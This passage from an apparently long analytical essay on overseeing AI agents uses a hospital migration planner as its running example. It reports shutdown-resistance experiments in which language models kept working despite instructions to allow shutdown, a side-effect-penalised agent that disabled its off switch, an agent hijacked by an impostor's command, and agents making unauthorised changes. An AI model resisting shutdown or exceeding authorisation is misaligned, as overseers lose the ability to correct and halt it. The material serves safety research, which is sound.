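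The choice of team matters because control over an AI agent is usually divided. The developer, the organisation using the agent and the company running the servers can each stop part of the activity, but often none can stop all of it. The hospital may therefore need a joint strategy with its data centre and the planner's developer, who have different information and may be unreachable at night. Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to halt an agent at each site where someone can do so.

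His account of where to put the controls helps make H_k true. When a model "sends an email", it only produces a request, and an ordinary program that holds the email account carries it out. Whoever controls that program can revoke a credential, close an account or cut a connection, whatever the model produces. This makes it realistic to require that overseers can halt the system "whatever the AI does", provided the model's permissions don't extend to the controls.

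A stop that outsiders can trigger is also a hazard. Perez describes a stranger who copied the display name of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent obeyed, erased its files and handed over its administrator rights. The hospital also needs an invariant that only overseers can halt the migration, or an attacker could leave the emergency room halfway between two sites.

### Overseers who could halt and don't

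In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Any of the riders who passed him could have halted the escalator within one step, but for more than twenty minutes none of them pressed the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. Perez also cites a finding that pilots abandon only about 3 percent of unstable approaches, although the rules require them to abandon all of them. The crew at Warsaw could also have abandoned their landing.

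Carey and Everitt treat the human's decision as part of the definition of control. In their model, H = 0 means that the human requests shutdown, S = 0 means that the system shuts down, and U is how good the outcome is for the human, with 0 as neutral. They define three properties:

- *Obedience*: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If someone requests shutdown, the system certainly shuts down. The "do" means that this covers requests the human would never in fact have made.
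- *Vigilance*: whenever the human's information implies that letting the system continue has a lower expected U than shutting it down, the human requests shutdown.
- *Caution*: the expected value of U if the system shuts down is at least 0.

An AI is *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant. Carey and Everitt prove that such an AI has an expected U of at least 0. When continuing looks worse than stopping, the human asks the AI to stop, and it does. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The outcome is therefore on average at least as good as always stopping, which has an expected U of at least 0 because the AI is cautious.

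An AI can make itself so indispensable that overseers have good reason not to halt it, even when they can. Suppose letting the planner continue has a 90 percent chance of a gain of 1 and a 10 percent chance of a loss of 20, for an expected value of −1.1. If stopping is worth 0, a vigilant overseer stops the planner. But if the planner has arranged for the clinics to fail without it, stopping may be worth −5, and a vigilant overseer can reasonably let it run. The hospital has then lost effective control, even though the switch works and the overseer is paying attention.

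An AI might also shut down at the right times without being told, which the paper calls *shutdown alignment*. In one example, a chatbot manipulates its user, works out what the user wants, and then does the opposite of what the user says. It shuts down whenever it should, but if the user simply wants to be obeyed, it does worse than if it had been switched off. Carey and Everitt call an AI *non-obstructive* if it would still do at least as well as shutdown after the human's values and behaviour changed. They prove that an AI is non-obstructive, for all changes that don't undermine vigilance, if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

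Overseers can't directly check whether these definitions are met. Vigilance and caution refer to the human's true utility function, and Carey and Everitt acknowledge that anyone who could write that function down could have the AI maximise it. Obedience doesn't refer to that function, but it describes how one particular AI would behave, so establishing it requires predicting the AI. C_k requires the halt to work however the AI behaves, and overseers can establish it by examining permissions and wiring.

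### When better information leads an AI to ask less

An AI that shares its overseers' goals might still act without asking them. In the original off-switch game, an AI may act, switch itself off, or wait for a human to decide. If the human is rational and fully informed, an AI that shares the human's goals never has a reason to avoid being switched off. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows.

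In one of their examples, an AI has code that would delete some files on a human's computer. Only the human can see whether the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI can see whether the code is type A or B. All six combinations are equally likely. Both players get the payoff below if the code runs and 0 if it doesn't.

| Version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
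| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the human sees only the first digit of the version number. The best policy is for the AI always to ask. The human refuses if the digit is 1, because running the code would then lose 0.75 on average, and agrees if it is 2. The average payoff is 1.

In this example, giving the human more information, by showing them the whole version number, makes it optimal for the AI to defer less. If the AI still always asked, the average would rise to 7/6, but the players can get 4/3 if the AI runs code A without asking and asks only about code B. The human can then infer from being asked that the code is B, and so refuse on version 1.0, where B would crash the computer, and agree on the others.

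Garber and colleagues prove that giving the AI less information can have the same effect, as can giving it a larger but still limited set of messages to send the human. The effect disappears when the AI can report everything it observes. In the example, an AI that could report "this is code A" would lose nothing by always asking, and the average payoff would rise to 5/3.

The model has only one round, assumes a perfectly rational human and treats asking questions as having no downside. It also doesn't show how often such cases arise in practice. Still, it gives reason to doubt that better dashboards automatically give overseers more control. When the AI runs code A, it bypasses the off switch, so the human can't force a halt, even though both players want the same thing. If the hospital wants overseers to keep the ability to halt the system, it has to make the AI unable to bypass the switch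 and accept that this will sometimes lead to worse outcomes.

### Shutdown experiments

In tests, AI models have sometimes interfered with their own shutdown. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen language models. The models had to solve a series of maths problems, and partway through they learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still answered further problems.

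*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports how often the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown. Without an instruction to allow it, they resisted in 88 to 95 percent of trials. When the user's message included that instruction, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of trials when the instruction made clear that it should allow shutdown even if this interrupted its task. It resisted in 2 percent when told that the instruction took priority over all others.

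Schlatter and colleagues were surprised to find that models were less likely to obey the instruction in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than in the user's message. The highest rate of resistance despite an explicit instruction was 97 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 96 to 98.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team replied that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. Thorstad reports that the resistance disappeared completely when the team gave three leading models the stronger instruction to comply and told them exactly how to do so. It also disappeared when the models learned that they would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system, which is hard to reconcile with a strong drive to survive.

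The reply is convincing about these experiments, and it fits the large effect of wording that Schlatter and colleagues themselves found. But it doesn't rule out that the models recognized that a shutdown would stop them from finishing and gave the clear instruction more weight. Nobody can write a clear instruction for every conflict in advance. Perez cites a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios in which models resisted shutdown about 16 percent of the time, one of the lowest rates among the kinds of misalignment tested.

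The exact rate of interference matters less for the invariant than for predicting behaviour. H_k was false for any model that could interfere with its shutdown, whether it did so in 97 percent of trials or in none. The experiments show that AG EF halt gives little assurance when the only path to a halt depends on the AI's cooperation, since a change of wording raised one model's cooperation from 28 percent to 98 percent.

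### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad doubts that the shutdown problem supports the larger fears people have attached to it. He questions the claim that it is difficult to design a competent AI that will shut down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe.

The best-known argument that a wide range of AI systems will resist shutdown is that nearly any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running. Thorstad replies that an AI may have several goals at once, including respect for what people want, and that staying on may serve one goal while defeating another. He adds that an existential catastrophe would make most goals much harder to achieve. He also points out that the experiments were one study of one task, that none of the models was about to cause serious harm, and that most of the remaining resistance came from a single model.

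Thorstad also examines two formal results. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses it. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it has manipulated the button. Thorstad responds with the example of his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. He argues that a request to shut down is evidence that continuing may be disastrous, and that an agent that cares about people's wishes won't be indifferent to defying the request.

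This is a good reply for an AI that trusts its overseers' judgement. It is weaker for an AI that knows something they don't, like the one with the file-deletion code, which gives it a reason to discount the request.

The other result, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, assumes that an AI is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. In a new situation with many alternatives to shutting down, most of those functions give at least one alternative a higher reward than shutting down. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible because models generalise. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one.

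Thorstad's last objection is that training agents not to resist shutdown can make them perform worse. Cullen and colleagues trained agents to be neutral about how long they keep running, so that they have no reason to resist shutdown. The training worked in simple grid worlds where agents collect coins and can press a button to get more time. But a neutral agent picks the length of its run at random. Suppose a short run yields one coin and a long run yields 100. An ordinary agent takes the long run and gets 100, while a neutral one averages about 50. Cullen and colleagues know about this problem, but Thorstad argues that the lost performance is worth accepting only if the danger is real.

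Even if he is right, overseers have reasons to want C_k. Switches fail, contractors forget to record which link they used, and an AI can do serious damage by mistake without resisting anyone. His argument about the burden does apply here, though. To maintain C_k, the hospital has to keep the planner away from every account that could affect the halting procedure, so a person has to carry out any step that touches those accounts. If that means three of the 40 steps, it takes someone an afternoon. If the AI's whole job is to manage the hospital's network, people could end up doing most of the work.

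## Irreversibility and harm: "no irreversible harm so far"

Overseers who can halt a plan at any moment also want it to have caused no permanent harm before they halt it. In "no irreversible harm so far", "so far" refers to the past, "irreversible" refers to every possible future, and "harm" implies a comparison with something that didn't happen.

### "So far": a flag that never resets

A history variable takes care of the past. Let h be one that is false when the plan starts, turns true at the first irreversible harm and then stays true:

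h′ = h ∨ e

Here e is true if the latest step or event did irreversible harm. "No irreversible harm so far" is then ¬h. Adding h to the state doesn't change what the plan does.

The step check for ¬h requires that if h is false before a step, it is still false afterwards. A step that does no irreversible harm passes. Once h is true, every later step passes trivially, because the check only constrains steps that start with h false. Overseers therefore need to keep checking whether h is still false, and to decide in advance what happens if it isn't.

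No computer in the hospital contains h, though. At best, the monitoring software contains a flag that turns true when a detector reports an irreversible harm. If the software tests the records only every two hours, an hour-long outage can start and end between tests without setting the flag. To infer ¬h from a false flag, the overseers need the domain assumption that a detector reports every irreversible harm. If the system is diagnosable with a delay of D steps, a false flag shows only that no irreversible harm had happened up to D steps ago. Some harms may never be detected, such as someone secretly copying a patient's diagnosis.

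A false alarm would also end the plan for good if the flag could never be reset. If the hospital lets someone reset it, the flag's meaning changes from "no detector has reported a harm" to "no detector has reported a harm that this person accepted as real".

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a study of which actions by AI agents people can reverse, includes a working history variable. The study's software records whether an agent has read any data in the current session. Once the agent has read data, the software treats any call that could send data out as irreversible, unless every destination is on an approved list.

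They replayed recorded agent runs to see where the rule would have required a person's approval. In 29 runs, an attack succeeded and they could link it to a particular action. The rule would have paused all 29 actions, while a simpler rule that only distinguishes reading from writing would have paused 18. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the rule would have required approval nine more times than the simpler rule's 1,895. It caught the 11 additional actions only because it treats visiting a web page as a possible leak. A replay also can't show what the agent or the user would have done after the pause.

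### "Irreversible": no way back

Automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions, has an exact definition of a reversible action. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, state it for STRIPS, a simple planning language in which a state is a set of facts and an action adds some facts and deletes others. Let S be a set of states. An action a is *uniformly S-reversible* if there is one sequence of actions π such that, for every state s in S where a is possible,

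π(a(s)) = s

In other words, doing a and then π always leads back to where things were.

Whether a step is reversible depends on the choice of S. Suppose the hospital has storage sites A, B and C, and a step deletes the copy at A. If S contains only states with an intact copy at B, the step is reversible, because "copy B to A" restores the old state. If S also contains states where A had the only copy, the step is irreversible. If S contains some states where the other copy is at B and some where it is at C, each state has a sequence that restores the old state, but no single sequence works for all of them. Overseers who don't know where the other copy is are then in the same position as those who had two switches and time to press only one.

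Deciding whether an action is reversible can take a lot of computation. If the sequence of actions that undoes it has to work in every possible state, and its length is at most polynomial, the problem is NP-complete. Under standard assumptions, the problem is harder still if the sequence has to work only in the states that satisfy some formula. This requirement is weaker, but it leaves much more to check, because a sequence that works in every state can involve only the facts in the action's own preconditions.

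For real plans, the definition is too strict in one way and too lax in another. It requires every fact to return to its old value, including facts nobody cares about. On the other hand, it is satisfied if a suitable sequence merely exists, even if nobody can carry it out. "No available sequence of actions restores what mattered" is closer to what overseers mean, but it leaves four things open:

- *Who must be able to restore it.* A specialist firm may be able to recover a wiped disk when the hospital's own staff can't.
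- *At what cost.* Clerks could retype 200,000 patient files from paper, given a few years.
- *By when.* A restoration that takes three days is fine for old invoices and useless to a doctor in the emergency room.
- *Which features count.* A restored file usually has a new timestamp, which rarely matters, except perhaps in court.

### A loss that becomes permanent later

A harm may be reversible when it happens and become irreversible afterwards. Suppose step 22 silently drops the allergy notes of 300 patients. The old backup still has the notes, so the hospital could restore them. Every copy made after step 22 lacks them but passes the restore test, which compares each copy with the live records. Step 29 then deletes the old backup because two apparently good copies exist.

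Neither step looks irreversible by itself, since step 22 was an edit with a backup and step 29 deleted what seemed to be a spare. The condition e therefore has to cover every outstanding loss, not just new ones, and h should turn true at step 29. For the same reason, an overseer can't evaluate e from a list of action types.

### Five classes of action

Such lists are still useful as a first filter. Waghmare and Sufi's list covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use MCP, a common standard for connecting AI agents to software. Each tool belongs to one of five classes, some with exceptions that depend on how the agent uses the tool.

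| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act | 333 |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded, knowable cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unbounded effort | Ask every time | 39 |
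| R4, irreversible | Impossible | Never act alone | 115 |

An action counts as exactly restorable only if three conditions hold. There must be a full record of the earlier state. The agent must already be able to write that state back without help. No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A complete log may meet only the first condition.

These conditions fix several of the open parameters. For example, the actor has to be able to do the restoring, and a disclosure is irreversible however quickly someone deletes the message. But people can still apply the conditions differently, as a review of the list showed. Sufi, a co-author, rated 148 of the tools, and only 75 of his ratings matched the list. He rated 67 of the others as harder to reverse than their listed class and six as easier. The sample included all 31 tools listed as restorable, but he put only two of the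 148 in that class.

The 51 percent match doesn't measure how accurate the list is, because the only reviewer was not independent and, for 139 of the tools, approved AI-proposed ratings in batches. At least one of the AI's suggestions was wrong because it didn't account for a search tool's ability to write a file. The differences are still informative, because some came from different assumptions about whether outsiders might be watching, who could carry out the recovery, and whether to count possible failures. If the hospital leaves such questions open, two overseers could easily disagree about whether the same step is reversible.

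The right class may also depend on details that aren't clear from the tool's name. When Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened a browser tab with unsaved text in a simple text box, the text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three browsers lost unsaved text in a richer editor.

### The colleague's paragraph

Even restoring the earlier state perfectly can be wrong. In one experiment, Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a file after a colleague had changed a different paragraph.

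Restoring a snapshot from before the agent's edit brought back the original file exactly, but erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. A cautious rule, which restores the snapshot only if the file hasn't changed since the agent's edit, left the file as it was for a person to sort out. A three-way merge removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's paragraph. When the colleague had changed the same line as the agent, the merge also left the decision to a person.

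By the planning definition, restoring the snapshot is a complete success, because the file is back in its starting state. But people wanted the file as it would have been if the agent had never touched it, with the colleague's paragraph in it. Likewise, if the hospital undoes a day's migration by restoring yesterday's records, it loses everything doctors wrote today.

### Scores and costs

Many actions fall between fully reversible and irreversible because someone can partly make good their effects. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard for AI agents that scores each action from 0 to 1. Before the agent acts, the guard looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the action. An exact inverse scores w, a human expert's confidence in that inverse. An inverse that works only under some condition scores w if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A step that compensates only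 in part scores w × (1 − loss), and an irreversible effect scores 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the guard blocks the action if that score is below 0.80.

Suppose the hospital can cancel an order for new disks by paying a fee. If w is 0.95 and the expert sets the loss at 0.1, the score is 0.855 and the order may go ahead. If the expert sets the loss at 0.2, the score is 0.76 and the guard blocks the order. The expert chooses these numbers by hand, so the result is only as reliable as the expert's judgement.

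Kang and colleagues tested the guard with six models on simulated customer-service tasks in three domains. Average task reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Four of the six models gained 0.11 to 0.18 on airline tasks, while the stronger models often did worse. One stronger model's reward on retail tasks fell from 0.383 to 0.173. The researchers point out that reward doesn't measure how much harm the guard prevented, so the experiment can't show whether the guard prevented enough harm to justify the lost reward.

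Using the weakest step as the score also means that small losses never add up. Forty orders that each score 0.855 all pass, even if the hospital pays forty cancellation fees.

Costs do add up in the account by Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, which asks what happens when a user changes the instructions halfway through a task. Suppose the managers decide after step 30 that the records should stay at the old site after all. Zhai and colleagues' Irreversibility Cost Principle gives the cost of each earlier step that conflicts with the new instructions:

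- If the step only read something, there is nothing to undo.
- If it has an exact inverse, the cost is that of carrying out the inverse.
- If someone can only compensate for it, there is a cost that no method can avoid.
- If it is irreversible, nobody can fully satisfy the new instructions.

The proof follows directly from the definitions of the four classes, so the principle is more a way of organising the problem than a discovery. It is still useful in practice, because a cleverer planner can't lower these costs once the steps have happened, but the hospital can buy tools with better undo functions or move irreversible steps to the end of the plan.

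Zhai and colleagues also define a *reversibility ratio*, the share of the available tools that are read-only or exactly reversible. They infer that if the ratio is ρ, a run of n steps should contain at least (1 − ρ)n steps with unavoidable costs. With a ratio of 0.75, at least ten of the hospital's 40 steps would have such costs. This holds only if the plan uses its tools about equally often. If the plan ran one reversible copying tool for 38 of the 40 steps, at most two steps would have unavoidable costs.

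For the invariant, the hospital could keep a running total of the cost of making good all outstanding losses, and allow a step only if the total stays below a limit. This works like the risk budget for uncertain facts and avoids the problem of the forty fees.

### "Harm": compared with what?

The starting state can be the wrong target for an undo, as the colleague's paragraph showed. It can also be the wrong baseline for deciding whether anyone has been harmed.

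Suppose a patient with a serious infection scores 80 on a 100-point health scale at midnight. The planner has taken over passing lab results to the night doctor and is also moving records. During the night it makes her records unreadable for an hour and fails to pass on a result. By morning her score is 50. Her score would have fallen anyway, but by less.

| Baseline | Her score in the comparison | Loss |
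|---|---|---|
| Starting state: how she was at midnight | 80 | 30 |
| Inaction: the planner does nothing all night | 60 | 10 |
| Counterfactual outcome: the planner keeps the records readable and passes on the result | 70 | 20 |

Using the starting state as the baseline attributes the infection to the planner, and it can also miss real harm. If a recovering patient would have risen from 80 to 90, but the outage kept her at 80, a comparison with her state at midnight shows no loss.

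The inaction baseline doesn't blame the planner for the natural course of the disease, but it doesn't blame it for the missing lab result either, since an idle planner wouldn't have passed the result on. That seems wrong here, because the planner had taken over the job. The counterfactual baseline gives the most sensible answer, but only because somebody has specified what the planner should have done.

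### Richens and colleagues: a default action

The *counterfactual comparative account*, the most widely accepted definition of harm in philosophy, says that an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula that compares the action with a chosen *default action*. If U is how well off she actually is, and U\* is how well off she would have been under the default action, then

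harm = expected value of max(0, U\* − U)

where the expectation covers uncertainty about what would have happened.

Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. Both lead to 80 percent survival, since half of the 40 percent whom Treatment 1 doesn't help recover on their own. But with no treatment as the default, Treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0, while Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the 20 percent it kills would have lived without it. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1.

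If a patient in the example dies after Treatment 2, there is a 50 percent chance that she would have died anyway, and the survival statistics can't show whether she would have. Even with perfect sensors, the overseers might never know whether h is true. They need a causal model of what would have happened, and different models can fit the same data. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an upper limit on the harm when the model is unknown, and a cautious guard could use that limit.

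They also prove that an AI can't reliably avoid harm by maximising a score that depends only on the circumstances, its action and the outcome. Under fairly mild assumptions, for any such score, some change in the environment makes the best-scoring action needlessly harmful, even if the AI is retrained. Taking harm into account may reduce the benefit only slightly, at least in medicine. In their model of an antipsychotic drug, a dose below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90 percent and the benefit by only 2 percent.

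### Beckers and colleagues: a default level of wellbeing

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default *utility* instead of a default action. This is the level of wellbeing that a person could reasonably expect. An event harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- She ends up below the default level.
- The event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

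The harm is *strict* if, in addition, the alternative would not in fact have turned out even worse for her.

The default explains why keeping your golf clubs doesn't harm a friend who would have liked them, while not tipping a waiter may harm the waiter in the United States but not in much of Europe. These cases have the same causal facts and differ only in what people expect. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing a default, and regard that flexibility as a strength.

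This definition depends on what "caused" means. In one of their examples, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him. Their definition of causation lets us hold some facts fixed while we imagine the alternative, so the heart attack counts as harm even though he would have died either way. If we hold fixed that the cannonball didn't kill him, he would have lived without the heart attack. A simple comparison of the outcomes with and without the heart attack would miss this harm. Likewise, a step that wipes the hospital's records is harmful even if a burst pipe would have destroyed them a minute later.

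Richens and colleagues reach the same answer by counting only the direct effect of the action. They argue that no single rule about indirect effects fits every case. If a thief takes one dollar from Bob, which stops a better thief from taking two, most people would say that the first thief harmed Bob. If someone shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death, many would say that this didn't harm him, even though the causal structure is the same. So people have to say whether they mean direct or total harm.

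Whether an action strictly harms someone also depends on which alternatives are listed. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that steers into a fence to avoid a worse crash, injuring its driver, Bob. If the car's only other option was to do nothing, it harmed Bob but didn't strictly harm him. If it could also have alerted Bob, and he would then have steered clear, it strictly harmed him.

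### Cases that divide the two accounts

Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than her illness. Beckers and colleagues think the doctor clearly harmed her, though by accident. They object that there was no harm under Richens and colleagues' definition, because the obvious default action is to follow the guidelines, and the doctor did that. Richens and colleagues reply that someone who asks whether the drug harmed her has a different default in mind, which is no treatment, and that using this default gives the right answer, that it did harm her.

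The reply works, but a careless default can easily keep harm from being counted. If the hospital's overseers chose "carry out the approved plan" as the default, no approved step could count as harmful, and h would stay false whatever happened to the patients.

Richens and colleagues give their own counterexample to Beckers and colleagues' definition. A soldier is drowning, and his officer decides not to swim out to him. An enemy sniper then shoots the soldier. If the officer had tried to rescue him, a different sniper would have shot the soldier instead. The soldier would have been shot either way, so the officer's decision caused no total harm. But Beckers and colleagues' definition lets us hold fixed that the other sniper didn't fire, in which case the rescue would have succeeded. The definition therefore implies that the officer harmed the soldier, which is hard to accept.

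A default action seems the better choice for a guard on an AI's steps, because overseers can write it down beforehand and estimate expected harm before a step runs. The other definition is also harder to compute, though Beckers and colleagues expect the models people need in practice to be small. The hospital should pick a default that doesn't depend on the plan, such as "the old system keeps running, and somebody does every job the planner has taken over".

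### Penalising lost options instead

Some AI researchers have tried to avoid defining harm. They reason that most serious accidents close off options, so an agent that keeps options open should avoid most accidents, including ones nobody listed.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from an agent's reward. Let R(x; s) measure how easily the agent can reach state s from state x, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent is now in state x and the baseline state is b, the *relative reachability* penalty is

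d(x; b) = average over all states s of max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0)

Breaking a hundred vases therefore receives a larger penalty than breaking one, because it makes more states unreachable. An older penalty, which depended only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline, had the same maximum value in both cases.

They tested three baselines in small grid worlds, and the first two went wrong in instructive ways:

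- With the *starting state* as the baseline, an agent in a sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it, because eating it would have been an irreversible change.
- With *inaction from the beginning* as the baseline, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a belt collected its reward and, under most versions of the penalty, put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the agent paid a penalty for as long as it was intact.
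- *Stepwise inaction* compares each action with doing nothing at that one moment, and looks ahead to catch delayed effects. It avoided both problems.

Stepwise inaction also has a weakness. When an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so the agent is not penalized for lesser damage that the crash would have caused anyway.

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies some extra reward functions, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward of type i that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s, and let ∅ be doing nothing. The penalty is

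Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

scaled to the situation and multiplied by a weight. Five random reward functions were enough to produce cautious behaviour in one of their test worlds, even though none of them mentioned side effects.

The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that disables its off-switch increases what it can achieve. But an agent using the simplest version of AUP still disabled the switch. Suppose an extra reward function gives 1 for every step the agent stays on, discounted by a factor of 0.996 per step. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 under that function, and doing nothing now but disabling it at the next step is worth 249. The penalty is the difference, which is only 1, even though the agent would have been shut down if it had kept doing nothing. Turner and colleagues' remedy is to compare the two choices several steps later, assuming the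 agent does nothing more in the meantime.

Neither penalty gives the hospital an invariant, because a large enough reward can outweigh it. Krakovna and colleagues want this flexibility because a strict ban on irreversible changes would forbid some tasks entirely. For example, an agent asked to make an omelette has to break eggs. Their penalty also gives every state equal weight, so in principle losing a temporary file could count as much as losing a patient's history. They suggest that people could supply better weights. Calculating the penalty exactly requires comparing all pairs of states, which isn't feasible beyond small grid worlds.

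### What followed

Later work has mostly kept the idea of lost options and changed how agents measure or enforce it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes AUP in a broader study of AI systems that seek power. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a 2021 method by Grinsztajn and colleagues in which an agent uses the order of its observations to learn which actions are reversible.

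*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) adapts AUP to an agent that is uncertain about the state. Limiting the agent's impact is one of five separate goals, which are ranked so that task reward can't outweigh the safety goals. This removes the trade-off that made the earlier penalties unsuitable as invariants.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the reward functions with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller models, and adjust the weight of the penalty as the agent works. The agent becomes more cautious after each bad outcome and less cautious after each good one. They prove that the long-run rate of bad outcomes stays at or below a target, without assumptions about how the situations arise. This is useful when people can repair the mistakes. But a low rate of irreversible harm does not guarantee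 "none so far", and the method learns from the events that h is supposed to rule out.

Another way to avoid defining harm is to ask what the user authorised. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 office tasks and counted any change outside the user's authorisation as collateral damage. It occurred in 15.2 percent of runs, and in 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Authorisation is much easier to check than harm, and an unauthorised change is a good reason to stop a plan. But the managers authorised the deletion of the old backup, so this test would not have prevented the loss of the allergy notes.

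### The whole predicate

With these parts, the overseers can say what e means. It is true after a step or event if some feature on an agreed list meets both of these conditions:

- *Harm*: the feature is worse than its baseline by more than an agreed tolerance, and the plan contributed to this.
- *Irreversible*: the people responsible for restoring it have no strategy, based on what they can observe, that is sure to bring it back within the tolerance by the deadline and within the cost limit.

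The invariant is ¬h, where h′ = h ∨ e as before. While h is false, somebody can still repair every harm the plan has done. A guard that protects ¬h has to block any step that would cause an irreparable harm or make an existing harm irreparable, as step 29 did with the allergy notes.

Someone has to fix every parameter before this is true or false of a given state. The hospital's choices might be:

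| Parameter | Example |
|---|---|
| When "so far" begins | The start of step 1 |
| Whose losses count | Patients and the hospital |
| Features | Patients' survival and lasting health; completeness and secrecy of records |
| Tolerance | No lasting injury, no missing entry, no disclosure |
| Baseline | The old system keeps running, and somebody does every job the planner has taken over |
| Which effects count | All effects of a step, including those that depend on how staff react |
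| Who must be able to restore | The storage team on duty, without outside help |
| Cost limit | 100 staff hours for all outstanding losses together |
| Deadline | Ten minutes for emergency records, one day for others |
| Evidence | Restore tests against records from before the migration; a doctor's review of any patient affected by an outage |

Some of these choices are medical or moral, and no engineer should make those alone. The choices also interact. If the emergency records go down and the deadline is ten minutes, h turns true after ten minutes even if nobody acts. A guard therefore has to allow for the time a restoration takes.

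### Is every action irreversible?

A sceptic could argue that the whole project is confused because nothing is fully reversible. Time passes, disks wear out, and people remember what happened. Even in Krakovna and colleagues' grid worlds, an agent that pushes a box aside and then pushes it back ends up on the other side of the box. When Waghmare and Sufi created a database table and then deleted it, an empty internal table sometimes remained. If any permanent change counted as irreversible harm, h would turn true at step 1.

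The objection is correct about whole states, and it is a good reason not to use the planning definition unchanged. But the predicate above tests whether particular features are worse than they would have been, by more than a stated amount, and whether anyone can put that right. It doesn't require the world to return to an earlier state. An empty internal table or a new timestamp makes no patient worse off, so neither counts as irreversible harm.

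This answer depends heavily on the list of features. A harm that affects nothing on the list leaves h false, however serious it is. Penalties for lost options could help here. If a step closes off far more options than usual, the overseers can ask why, even if every listed feature looks fine. A rough measure of lost options is good enough, because they would use it only to decide when to ask.

The opposite worry is that hardly anything is irreversible given enough money and time, so a planner could excuse almost any damage by citing a very expensive or slow repair. The cost limit and the deadline are meant to prevent this. They matter for lost records and broken disks, but not for a patient's death or the leak of a diagnosis to a newspaper, which nobody can undo at any price.

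## Abstraction: what a finite list of formal predicates certifies and omits

The hospital's table of features, baselines and deadlines is still written in words, but a program that approves an agent's steps needs something smaller, such as a fixed list of facts that are each true or false. An *abstraction* maps a full state or history to such a list and discards everything else. With a finite list, a computer can examine every combination of facts and calculate the chance of reaching a bad one, but its conclusions apply only to the facts on the list.

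### From a transcript to a few facts

An AI agent's history is its transcript, which contains every instruction, tool call and reply so far. Transcripts can grow without limit, so nobody can check them all. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and check what agents do, describes how researchers label each situation with a few facts that matter for safety, such as "authenticated", "personal data exposed" or "budget exceeded". With n such facts, they can distinguish at most 2ⁿ situations. Computer scientists call this labelling *predicate abstraction*.

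*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses abstraction to predict unsafe situations. In one example, a household robot's situation includes whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. The method counts how often one situation follows another in recorded runs. When the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off, for instance, the stove came on next in 31 of 184 cases. A monitor uses these frequencies to estimate the chance that the robot will stay out of unsafe situations, and it intervenes when that chance is too low. In tests with household agents, prompting the agent again when the monitor intervened cut unsafe behaviour by 65 percent and preserved 80 percent of the tasks that agents completed without the monitor.

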